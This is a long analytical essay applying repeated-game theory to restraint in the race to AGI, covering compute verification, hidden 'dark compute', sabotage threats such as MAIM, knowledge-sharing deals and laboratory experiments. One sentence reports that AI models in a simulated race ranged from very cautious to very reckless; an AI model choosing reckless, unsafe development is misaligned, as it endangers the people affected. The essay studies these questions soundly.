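
Computing power is the most promising thing to count. In his essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that a chip can carry out only a limited number of calculations a second and that a few companies make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could therefore establish where the chips are and ask each owner to account for their use. Brundage calls the computing power left unexplained "dark compute" and argues that inspectors could reduce it to an acceptable level. He doubts that external signals alone could reveal whether a data centre is doing authorised work. He thinks verification is possible for frontier AI systems, though it would be infeasible for the many smaller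 ones.

The acceptable level of dark compute needn't be zero. Suppose the hazard in the pacing example is 0.6 and hidden chips could raise a firm's speed only from 0.5 to 0.7. The firm's profits would grow faster by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 per decade, which is less than the hazard, so cheating wouldn't be worthwhile even if nobody noticed. This assumes that the full hazard appears as soon as AI gets ahead of safety. If danger instead grows gradually from zero, the first small step ahead adds almost no danger, and even a little dark compute is tempting. Counting chips would also miss a better algorithm that let a developer progress faster with its declared computing power.

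Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume, are more pessimistic about traditional arms control. Inspectors can recognise much of the equipment in a nuclear programme because it has few other uses. But civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control. In repeated-game terms, players can get better signals of each other's actions only through disclosures whose harm may outweigh the benefits of the agreement.

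One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, using verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies' reasons to join would include government contracts and access to markets that the cartel could close to outsiders. The cartel could also punish a company that accelerated by excluding it from those markets. But these measures would identify military AI, whereas enforcing an agreement on pace requires detecting fast development of any kind. A laboratory could secretly train a powerful civilian model while complying with every rule about military systems.

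The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor, addresses the value of cheating rather than how to detect it. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state escape nuclear retaliation. A country that feared losing its missiles could disconnect their control systems from outside networks, choose among attack plans at random or smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities. A first strike would require an enormous number of steps to go right in an operation nobody could test. Fearon concludes that getting AGI first is unlikely to bring a military advantage large enough to justify a panicked race or a preventive attack.

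If he is right, the first-mover gain, M, is smaller, and restraint can survive with less reliable detection. In the running example with an arrival probability of 0.2, halving the gap between first and second prize lowers the required chance of detecting a round of acceleration from 37 to 21 per cent. Fearon also sees a shared American and Chinese interest in keeping AGI-enabled weapons from terrorists, though he expects the technology's peaceful uses to make cooperation extremely difficult.

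Karl Mueller, also in the volume, replies that leaders act on what they believe. If they think a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm them, they may accelerate or attack even if Fearon's assessment is correct.

### Would rivals carry out a dangerous punishment?

A developer that punishes racing by racing risks the same catastrophe as the offender does. The grim trigger is subgame-perfect in the running example, but both countries would still gain from calling off the race together.

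*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) proposes a stricter test, which the grim trigger fails. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where they would all prefer to switch to the behavior that the same equilibrium prescribes after a different history.

A punishment can pass the test if it benefits the punisher. Suppose that after Anna undercuts Ben, she has to charge the high price for one day while he charges the low one. Ben earns 5 that day instead of 3, so he has no reason to forgive her early. Anna gained 2 by undercutting and loses 3 the next day, so she is deterred if δ is at least two thirds. If she refuses the punishment and charges the low price too, she earns 1 instead of 0 that day, but the punishment moves to the next day and costs her 3. She therefore accepts it if δ is at least one third.

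The same approach works in the AGI example. The offender shows restraint for one round while its rival accelerates alone, and then both return to restraint. At an arrival probability of 0.2, the offender gains 3.8 by accelerating and then loses 6.6 in the penance round, a loss worth about 5.3 when it decides whether to cheat. If it refused the penance, it would gain 4 and lose the same 5.3. This one-round penance supports restraint at arrival probabilities up to one third, compared with about 0.37 for the grim trigger. One round of mutual acceleration was never enough to deter a country. The penance is still dangerous, because AGI might arrive during it, and the offender would then have only a 30 per cent chance of coming first.

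If accelerating alone is too dangerous, the punisher won't want to do it. With a catastrophe cost of 20 and an arrival probability of 0.4, accelerating alone for one round has a slightly lower expected payoff than mutual restraint, so the punisher would rather forgive. For the same reason, no country would be tempted to break the restraint by accelerating alone.

In the pacing model too, racing stops being a credible threat once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, because always racing is then no longer an equilibrium. But firms no longer need the threat to keep them pacing. At a hazard of 1.5, a firm that secretly raced forever without being discovered would get 0.333, less than the 0.4 from pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium for this case, each firm paces whatever the other has done.

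The threat matters at intermediate hazards. Fudenberg and Koh show that, at these hazards, racing is a firm's best reply to a detected violation, whatever it believes about its rival's hidden work. Their result doesn't rule out a joint decision to stop racing, but after a long secret race the firms may have little left to negotiate. When safety advances at half of full speed, it takes another three years to catch up after three years of racing, but at a hazard of 0.8 the firms would wait only about a year. An agreement to forgive is therefore more plausible after a short violation than after a long one.

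Punishments other than racing could avoid raising the shared risk of catastrophe, though the countries imposing a sanction would lose trade. Brundage proposes a series of responses with clear triggers, such as cutting off chip exports, switching chips off remotely, imposing tariffs or embargoes and, in extreme cases, threatening military action. In the running example with an arrival probability of 0.5, accelerating alone is worth 3 more than restraint, even with the race that follows. A sanction would have to reduce the offender's payoff by 6 in the next round to remove this advantage, because half of the time AGI arrives before anyone can impose it.

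### Sabotage as a threat

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Their methods could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically destroying a data centre.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, this punishment has to come before the other side has won. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why with a model of a nuclear first strike. The prize has to be worth more than

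(cost of the attack + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success

Suppose an attack reduces the attacker's payoff by 10 and retaliation would reduce it by another 1,000. If the strike has an even chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, attacking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 1,020. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the prize has to exceed 9,100. Tan argues that the winner of an AGI race has no such retaliation to fear. Fearon would dispute this if the loser kept its nuclear weapons, though nuclear retaliation could hardly be a routine punishment for training a model too quickly.

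In theory, sabotage could be a better punishment than racing, since it removes the cheater's lead without speeding up AI development, but it is less clear that anyone would carry it out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could follow through without using nuclear weapons. Mueller adds that a victim may not be able to identify who was behind a cyberattack or sabotage. This makes covert attacks safer for the attacker, but it also makes attacks on projects that comply with an agreement hard to deter.

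Better monitoring could undermine deterrence through sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards such deterrence as worth further study, but warns that better surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If frontier projects also became highly resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Restraint enforced by sabotage therefore needs monitoring that can expose a secret project without also exposing the saboteurs.

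Brundage distinguishes punishing a violation of agreed standards from attacking a project because it frightens its rivals. A threat encourages restraint only if the state making it would leave a restrained rival alone. If states would attack any project that came close to AGI, slowing down for safety would offer no protection.

The one-shot equilibrium in Root's model is mutual sabotage. States would sabotage even a restrained rival, although mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Root then adds repetition, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, and finds that all three make the competition worse.

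Repetition alone can't force the competition to get worse, because the countries can always play the one-round equilibrium every time. By Friedman's theorem, patient countries could do better. Even if the countries knew which round was the last, they would only return to sabotage in every round.

Repetition can increase the incentive to compete only if one round affects the next, so Root's result probably assumes that gains from sabotage or a breakthrough carry over into later rounds. Sabotage that gives a country an advantage of 1 is worth 1 in a single round. If the advantage lasts until AGI arrives, and the probability of arrival is 0.2 in each round, it is worth 5. The extra rounds then make sabotage more profitable, whereas in an ordinary repeated game they only add opportunities for punishment. The countries might instead expect the worst of each other and settle on a bad equilibrium,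 but then repetition would permit the worse outcome without requiring it.

In the last extension, Root lets existential and other large-scale risks accumulate, including misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Both countries have more reason to hold back when these dangers last, whereas a lasting advantage would make attacking early more attractive to each.

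## What changes when leads persist, or rivals are unequal or numerous?

Lasting leads, unequal rivals and larger numbers of rivals usually make restraint harder to sustain. A lasting lead keeps rewarding a developer that cheats, even after its rivals have responded. Unequal rivals face different temptations, and an agreement survives only if the most tempted one keeps to it. Extra rivals may leave each developer less tempted to accelerate, but they also create more ways for an agreement to fail.

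### Leads that outlast the punishment

In the RAND model, a country that breaks an agreement has an advantage for only one round, because progress doesn't accumulate. Real developers keep what they have learned, so a laboratory that races alone for a year may still be ahead after its rivals start racing.

A small lasting lead can break the agreement in the running example. At an arrival probability of 0.2, restraint is worth 72 and accelerating first is worth 65.4. Suppose one round of accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning the race that follows from 50 to 65 per cent. That race happens with probability 0.8, and first place is worth 80 more than second, so the lead adds 0.8 × 0.15 × 80 = 9.6. Accelerating first is then worth 75, which is more than restraint. The two are equal when the lead raises the chance of winning by about 10 percentage points.

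A low arrival probability also gives less protection than before. If nobody earned anything before AGI, a lead of just over 6 points would be enough to end restraint, no matter how unlikely AGI was in any one round, because the country would still have its lead when AGI came. A faster response helps only by keeping the lead small.

Leads can also fade, for example when rivals copy published results or hire each other's staff. If the lead halved every round, restraint could survive an initial lead of up to 31 points. Punishment could also be designed to remove the lead. In the pacing model, the follower races to catch up while the leader may wait. A penance round, in which the offender holds back while its victim accelerates, would have a similar effect. But the offender has to accept the penance while ahead, and a large lead gives it a reason to refuse.

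### Sharing knowledge to keep a rival out

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) criticises earlier repeated-game models of arms races for leaving out stocks of weapons or knowledge that last from one round to the next. In its model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI, and one starts ahead. In each round, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Until then, the states split the benefit of what both know, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of what only it knows.

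The states can avoid a race by making a deal. The laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older piece of knowledge each time it makes a discovery. If either breaks the deal, they race. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and fewer accidents happen because only one state is experimenting. However, the restraint isn't mutual, because the deal doesn't make the leader slow down.

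Whether the deal holds depends on the size of the gap. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead may see no need to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one the laggard breaks it, and with a gap of three or more the leader does. This pattern, which they call the Goldilocks effect, arises when ordinary advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching. If these advances are worth less, a laggard far enough behind gives up without being offered anything, and if they are worth too much, no gap allows a deal.

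Higher stakes can encourage sharing here, whereas in the RAND model a larger difference between first and second prize makes acceleration more tempting. Losing the race in the same example carries a penalty of 4 a round. When Stafford and Trager reduce this to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because it no longer has enough to lose from being overtaken.

Paying the laggard cash not to race can fail where sharing knowledge works. Under a cash deal, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it loses its chance, and the leader will stop paying before that. The deal therefore unravels backward from the final payment. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to race again. Cash deals can still last if discoveries are rare enough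 that the final payment is a long way off.

Stafford and Trager also find that a deal can survive when the leader can't check whether the laggard is researching in secret. This works if transformative AI is probably far away, or if accidents are likely or severe, since an accident would expose the secret research. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share something at fixed intervals. But an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

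Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the evidence on the bargain is mixed. The historian Dane Swango denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to seek weapons. The treaty is also a better precedent for leaders dealing with laggards than for two leaders dealing with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were close rivals, kept adding warheads to their long-range missiles until the late 1980s.

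### One condition for each player

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are identical, so one condition covers both. If the countries differ, each has its own version of the grim-trigger condition, with its own M, K, interim payoffs and estimate of h. Mutual restraint requires both conditions to hold.

Suppose one country has a 75 per cent chance of winning when both go at the same pace. As before, accelerating alone multiplies a country's odds of coming first by 7/3. This would raise the leader's chance from 75 to 87.5 per cent, making its M 10, and the laggard's from 25 to about 44 per cent, making its M 15. Whether the agreement lasts therefore depends on the laggard, which has more to gain from accelerating. The table shows the highest arrival probability at which each country would keep to the agreement, for this difference and two others.

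| Difference between the countries | More tempted country | Less tempted country |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning at equal pace: 25% or 75% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Catastrophe cost (K): 2 or 5 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Gap between first and second prize: 120 or 80 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Differences of opinion about h work the same way. In the running example, a country that puts h at 0.2 would keep the agreement, but one that puts h at 0.5 would break it. If the more patient country knows what its rival believes, it will expect a betrayal and accelerate at once. The government or company that thinks AGI is closest can therefore start a race that nobody else wanted, even if it is wrong.

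An unequal agreement may hold where an equal one fails. If the 75 per cent leader paid the laggard about 0.8 a round for as long as both showed restraint, the limit would rise from 0.38 to 0.43. The payments wouldn't unravel as they do in Stafford and Trager's model, because here the gap between the countries doesn't grow.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, proves a similar result for a game played once. Each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the most reckless player, so anyone more careful gives up a chance of winning without making the world safer. In any equilibrium in which nobody randomises, all players therefore choose the same level of restriction, even if they value winning differently.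 Whether a given level can be an equilibrium depends only on the player who values winning most.

### A moratorium between a frontrunner and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* works out separate conditions for a frontrunner and a laggard in a race to superintelligence. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it built. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely. Somebody builds superintelligence even if both pause, so the word "moratorium" is slightly misleading.

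A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if some of the benefits spread. Loss of control harms both states equally. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how large that harm must be before each state would pause, assuming that the winner takes everything and racing multiplies a state's odds by about 4.5.

| Frontrunner's chance at equal pace | Frontrunner pauses if laggard pauses | Frontrunner pauses if laggard races | Laggard pauses if frontrunner pauses | Laggard pauses if frontrunner races |
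|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | above 1.6 | above 8.9 | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
| 75% | above 0.3 | above 3.9 | above 2.9 | above 13.8 |
| 90% | at any cost | above 1.0 | above 3.7 | above 16.8 |

Mutual pausing is an equilibrium only if the cost exceeds the laggard's threshold in the fourth column. That threshold rises as the laggard falls behind, because racing can increase a distant laggard's small chance of winning several times over and endangers the world only if the laggard wins. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also linked falling behind to unsafe choices.

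The paper sorts the outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only equilibrium is a race. Trust is a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses even though it knows the laggard will race. For example, if the frontrunner's chance of winning is 90 per cent and the harm from losing control is set at 2, the laggard triples its chance of winning to 33 per cent by racing. The frontrunner still prefers to pause, because racing would make its own likely victory dangerous.

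Subversion is a problem for any agreement that relies on retaliation, because the frontrunner would rather pause whatever the laggard does, so its threat to race isn't credible. Subversion can't happen in the RAND model, where a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger. The frontrunner would need another punishment, such as cutting off technology it had been sharing.

The paper's formulas complicate its claim that the temptation to race peaks when the states are level. Between equals, a race is the only equilibrium up to a cost of 1.6 and remains one possible equilibrium up to 8.9. If the frontrunner has a 75 per cent chance of winning, a race is the only equilibrium up to a higher cost, 2.9.

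A less decisive victory favours a moratorium. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, the cost of losing control at which two equal states would pause would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. Making the contest less predictable can lower this threshold by the same amount. The paper interprets this unpredictability as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the states always builds it in the formulas, so the uncertainty is about who wins. The results also depend on the assumed 15 per cent risk. At 5 per cent, equal states would pause only if losing control cost more than 2.9.

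The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. It cites the safety institutes founded in several countries and a 2023 poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity. But the laggard's view matters most, and American opinion is weak evidence of how China's government judges the risk. The paper leaves repeated play, more than two states and differing beliefs to future work.

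### More than two players

Suppose n developers compete. One wins 100 and the others get 20 each. If all show restraint, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A developer that accelerates alone is favored 7 to 3 over each restrained rival, so its chance of winning is 7/(7 + 3(n − 1)). The last column shows the result of applying the grim-trigger condition with the interim payoffs and K unchanged.

| Players | Chance if all show restraint | Chance if accelerating alone | First-mover gain (M) | Highest h for restraint |
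|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 16.0 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 33% | 54% | 16.4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 20% | 37% | 13.5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 10% | 21% | 8.5 | 0.57 |

Adding a third player slightly increases the temptation to accelerate, because a player that accelerates takes some of the chance of winning from two rivals instead of one. With ten players, accelerating becomes less attractive, because a player that accelerates will probably still lose to one of the other nine, yet it bears the full harm of a catastrophe.

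Profits before AGI could reverse this. In the two-player example, a developer that accelerates alone earns 2 more per round than it would under mutual restraint. If it could earn an extra 2 at the expense of each of nine restrained rivals, F would be 21 instead of 5, and ten players could sustain restraint only at arrival probabilities below about 0.13.

With more developers, restraint also has to be profitable for more parties at the same time. If each developer independently had a 10 per cent chance of finding it unprofitable, an agreement would suit everyone 81 per cent of the time with two developers and 35 per cent of the time with ten. The chance would fall less steeply if the same event, such as a technical breakthrough, made restraint unprofitable for all of them at once.

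Enforcement also gets harder with more developers. When two developers have an agreement and one sees clear signs of secret acceleration, it knows who is responsible. With ten, there are nine suspects, and if the evidence doesn't identify the offender, the others can punish it only by racing, which punishes everyone. False alarms also become more common. If inspectors wrongly accuse each honest developer in 2 per cent of rounds, somebody faces a false accusation in about 4 per cent of rounds with two developers and 18 per cent with ten.

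Polborn goes further and concludes that two players are the worst case, as long as none values winning more than it fears catastrophe. In his numerical example, the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and loosening restrictions by 1 per cent improves a player's odds against each rival by about 3 per cent. The lowest risk of catastrophe in any equilibrium is 6.7 per cent with two players and 6.1 per cent with three. For ten, his formula gives 2.6 per cent, but it accounts only for the possibility that a player gains by becoming slightly more reckless. At that level of risk, a player would gain by loosening its restrictions by half. Ruling out gains from larger steps as well raises the figure to about 3.4 per cent, so his conclusion still holds in this example, though adding players reduces the risk by less than the formula suggests.

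### Splitting the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about competition in a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

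In Polborn's earlier model, restrictions have no downside except reduced competitive strength, and the most reckless player determines the risk for everyone. In the later model, every firm has a budget, and money spent on safety isn't available for speed. Because the models address different questions, an extra competitor could make each firm less willing to take a reckless gamble while also leading the industry to spend less on safety.

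Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where she teaches, that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Tan's suicide region depends on the same comparison between racing and staying out.

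The cutoff matters for proposals to limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives reverses at the cutoff. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Mergers would also leave fewer developers to monitor, but in the running example, going from ten developers to three would nearly double each one's first-mover gain.

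The model isn't a repeated game, so its firms don't restrain each other by threatening to retaliate. A firm can still benefit from credibly committing to spend more on safety and move more slowly, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. A cautious public project could have the same effect. In the RAND model with M greater than K, however, a country that committed to restraint would only make it safe for its rival to accelerate. Whether one developer should slow down first therefore depends on how its rivals would respond, and the two models make opposite predictions about that.

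## Do people, AI models and companies show restraint?

People, AI models and companies sometimes show restraint, but much less reliably than the folk theorems would allow. In laboratory games, many people defect even when they could sustain cooperation, and cooperation becomes common only when it is worthwhile even for a player who seriously doubts that her partner will cooperate. In a laboratory version of the AI race, people chose unsafe development more than half the time, and AI models ranged from very cautious to very reckless. Anthropic slowed down in 2026, but its own security problems explain this better than any understanding with its rivals.

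### How much trust does restraint require?

If a country is certain that its rival will use the grim trigger, the grim-trigger condition determines whether restraint is its better choice. But permanent acceleration is also an equilibrium, so the country can't be certain. It has to weigh how likely its rival is to choose restraint and how much it would lose by being wrong.

Economists usually simplify this problem to two strategies, the grim trigger and permanent acceleration. The table shows a country's expected totals in the running example when the chance of AGI in each round is 0.2.

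| Own strategy | Rival uses the grim trigger | Rival always accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 72 | 55 |
| Always accelerate | 65.4 | 59 |

A country that chooses the grim trigger gains 6.6 if its rival does the same. If the rival accelerates, the country loses 4, because it spends one round holding back alone. If p is the probability that the rival uses the grim trigger, restraint is the better choice when

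6.6p ≥ 4(1 − p)

which means that p must be at least 0.38.

The beliefs below that threshold make up the basin of attraction of defection. The name comes from imagining a large population in which players gradually switch to whichever strategy earns more. The population drifts towards permanent acceleration if fewer than 38 per cent of players start with the grim trigger, and towards restraint if more do. Cooperation is risk dominant if the basin covers less than half of the possible beliefs. A player who thinks her rival is equally likely to cooperate or defect then does better to cooperate.

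| Arrival probability (h) | Trust that restraint requires |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 73% |
| 0.35 | 92% |

Restraint is an equilibrium in this example up to an arrival probability of about 0.37, but it is risk dominant only up to about 0.24. Between those values, two countries could sustain restraint, but each would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would try it.

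The payoff for holding back alone also matters now, although it does not affect the grim-trigger condition. Suppose a country that held back alone lost 5 in a round without AGI, instead of earning nothing. At an arrival probability of 0.2, a round has an 80 per cent chance of passing without AGI, so the expected loss from holding back against a racing rival would rise from 4 to 8. Mutual restraint would still be an equilibrium, but the trust it requires would rise from 38 per cent to 8/(8 + 6.6), or about 55 per cent.

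### What people do in repeated games

To study games with no fixed end, experimenters have a computer decide at random after each round whether to continue. The chance of another round serves as the discount factor. Roth and Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. When they raised the chance of another round from 0.105 to 0.895, cooperation in the first round rose only from 19 to 36 per cent. But their subjects faced a programmed opponent and played only one repeated game under each set of conditions.

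*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) reported a much larger effect among people who played several repeated games. Cooperation was about four times as common when the chance of another round was 0.75 as in a prisoner's dilemma played once. People also cooperated more when they didn't know which round would be the last than in games of a known length that lasted just as long on average, as backward induction would predict.

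Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 such papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices, in their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, published in a journal in 2018). They used the data to estimate how people would behave in Roth and Murnighan's game. If mutual cooperation scores 1 and mutual defection scores 0, a lone defector in that game scores 1.5 and the other player scores −0.5. The table also shows how much trust cooperation requires, calculated in the same way as for the two countries. The last three columns give the estimated share of people who cooperate in the first round of their first, seventh and fifteenth repeated games.

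| Chance of another round | Trust required | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | Cooperation never pays | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 6% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners behave much the same whatever the chance of another round. With experience, they learn to defect where cooperation can't last and to cooperate where it requires little trust. In the middle row, where cooperating makes sense only if the other player is at least 50% likely to cooperate, experience hardly changes the average cooperation rate.

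AGI developers will not get fifteen attempts, so the first column is probably the best guide to their behaviour. Encouragingly, about half of beginners cooperate even when they have no selfish reason to. But beginners respond only weakly to the prospect of future play, and the folk theorems rely on that response. Even in the most favourable row, only 62 per cent of people start by cooperating, so if they are paired at random, both partners do so in only about 39 per cent of pairs. By the fifteenth game, the share of such pairs is about 65 per cent.

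Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested whether people learn to cooperate when cooperation is possible in theory. Each of 266 students played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new partner for each game. A lone defector earned 50 points in a round and her partner earned 12, while mutual defectors earned 25 each. The experimenters varied the reward for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round to create six versions of the game. In each version, the payoffs determine how much trust cooperation requires.

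| Reward for mutual cooperation | Trust required if the chance of another round is 1/2 | Trust required if it is 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Cooperation never pays | 81% |
| 40 | 72% | 27% |
| 48 | 38% | 16% |

In the version where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as the students gained experience. Where it was an equilibrium, cooperation did not always rise, and it sometimes stayed low even after many games. Across the three versions where it was also risk dominant, cooperation rose on average but fell in several sessions. It reached a high level only when both the reward and the chance of another round were high enough. The larger set of experiments in the survey supports the same conclusion.

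The grim-trigger threshold is therefore too optimistic as a forecast for the AGI race. Two countries facing an arrival probability of 0.3 would be like the students who needed 72 per cent trust. Restraint would be an equilibrium, but they might well not reach it.

In work that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, Aoyagi and Fréchette found that people cooperate more when they get better information about what their partners did. Duffy and Ochs found that cooperation grows with experience when people keep the same partner, but not when partners change from round to round. The leading AI developers face the same few rivals year after year, but have poor information about each other.

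They can also talk to each other, which most of these students could not. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, argues that communication changes how patient players must be to cooperate. He derives a new patience threshold for players who can talk before they choose, and finds in laboratory experiments that it helps predict cooperation.

### Reciprocity in a race with a finish line

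In the games above, no lead lasts, so a player can soon stop the losses from a rival's defection by defecting too. But a race ends when someone finishes first, so defecting in return may come too late to change who wins. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that shows how much this matters.

Two developers compete for a final prize B, which takes W rounds of safe development to reach. In every round they also split a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer pays a cost c and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed s, but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is r for a developer that is always unsafe, and proportionally lower for one that is unsafe some of the time. An unsafe developer may also lose a round's revenue if it is caught, but the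 calculations below leave this out.

Han and colleagues set b at 4, c at 1 and s at 1.5. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it takes 60 per cent of the market and earns 2.4, while the safe one earns 0.6, which is the remaining 1.6 minus the cost of safety.

Each developer in the model is always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. Conditionally safe developers play tit for tat, starting safe and then copying the other developer's last move. Developers imitate whoever is doing better and occasionally try something new. Perfectly rational developers would instead reason backwards from the last round, because the number of rounds is fixed. A safe strategy tends to displace the unsafe one if it is risk dominant, which means that it earns more than the unsafe one against an even mix of the two.

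Suppose first that the prize is so distant that it adds almost nothing to the average payoff per round. An always-safe developer earns 1 against its own kind and 0.6 against an unsafe rival, or 1.6 in all. An always-unsafe developer earns 2.4 and 2, or 4.4, multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. Safety is risk dominant if

1.6 > 4.4(1 − r)

so r has to be above 0.64.

A conditionally safe developer also earns 1 against its own kind. Against an unsafe rival, it has one bad round and then speeds up, so over a long race it averages almost 2. The unsafe developer earns about 2 against either type, because a conditional rival stops being easy to exploit after the first round. The condition becomes

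3 > 4(1 − r)

and r only has to be above 0.25. Reciprocity has made safety viable at a much lower risk.

When the prize is close and far larger than the market revenue, copying an unsafe developer gains the conditional developer almost nothing. The unsafe developer gets ahead in the first round. The conditional developer copies it in the second, but they then move at the same speed, so the gap never closes and the unsafe developer takes the whole prize. In this case, both safe strategies are risk dominant only if r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78.

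The table shows how this changes with the length of the race, for a prize of 10,000. The second column gives the risk above which two developers earn more if both are safe than if both are unsafe.

| Rounds to the prize | Both earn more by being safe | Always safe is risk dominant | Conditionally safe is risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | r above 0.34 | r above 0.78 | r above 0.77 |
| 10,000 | r above 0.45 | r above 0.68 | r above 0.44 |
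| 1,000,000 | r above 0.50 | r above 0.64 | r above 0.25 |

In the short race, when the risk is between 0.34 and about 0.78, developers would all be better off if they all acted safely, but they end up acting unsafely. Han and colleagues find that this range grows when more teams compete, because it becomes more likely that at least one will cut corners and win.

However, their payoffs overstate how much reciprocity helps in the long race. A conditional developer facing an unsafe rival is itself unsafe for nearly the whole race, but the payoff formula leaves out its risk of a setback. Including that risk raises the last figure in the table from 0.25 to about 0.50, which means reciprocity still helps, but much less.

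The correction also affects their most surprising conclusion, that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking if the prize is distant. This advice is meant for cases in which developers stay safe although they would earn more by being unsafe. For the conditional strategy in the longest race, these cases occur at risks between 0.25 and 0.50, and the correction removes almost all of that range. The conclusion also relies on measuring social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out anyone else their products might harm.

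### People in a laboratory AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han turned this model into an experiment. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company competing against one other, with the same market payoffs as above. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had made the most progress won 100 points, worth two pounds, and tied players split the prize.

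The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. The loser faced no such risk. The table gives the average totals for players who never change their choice.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
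|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

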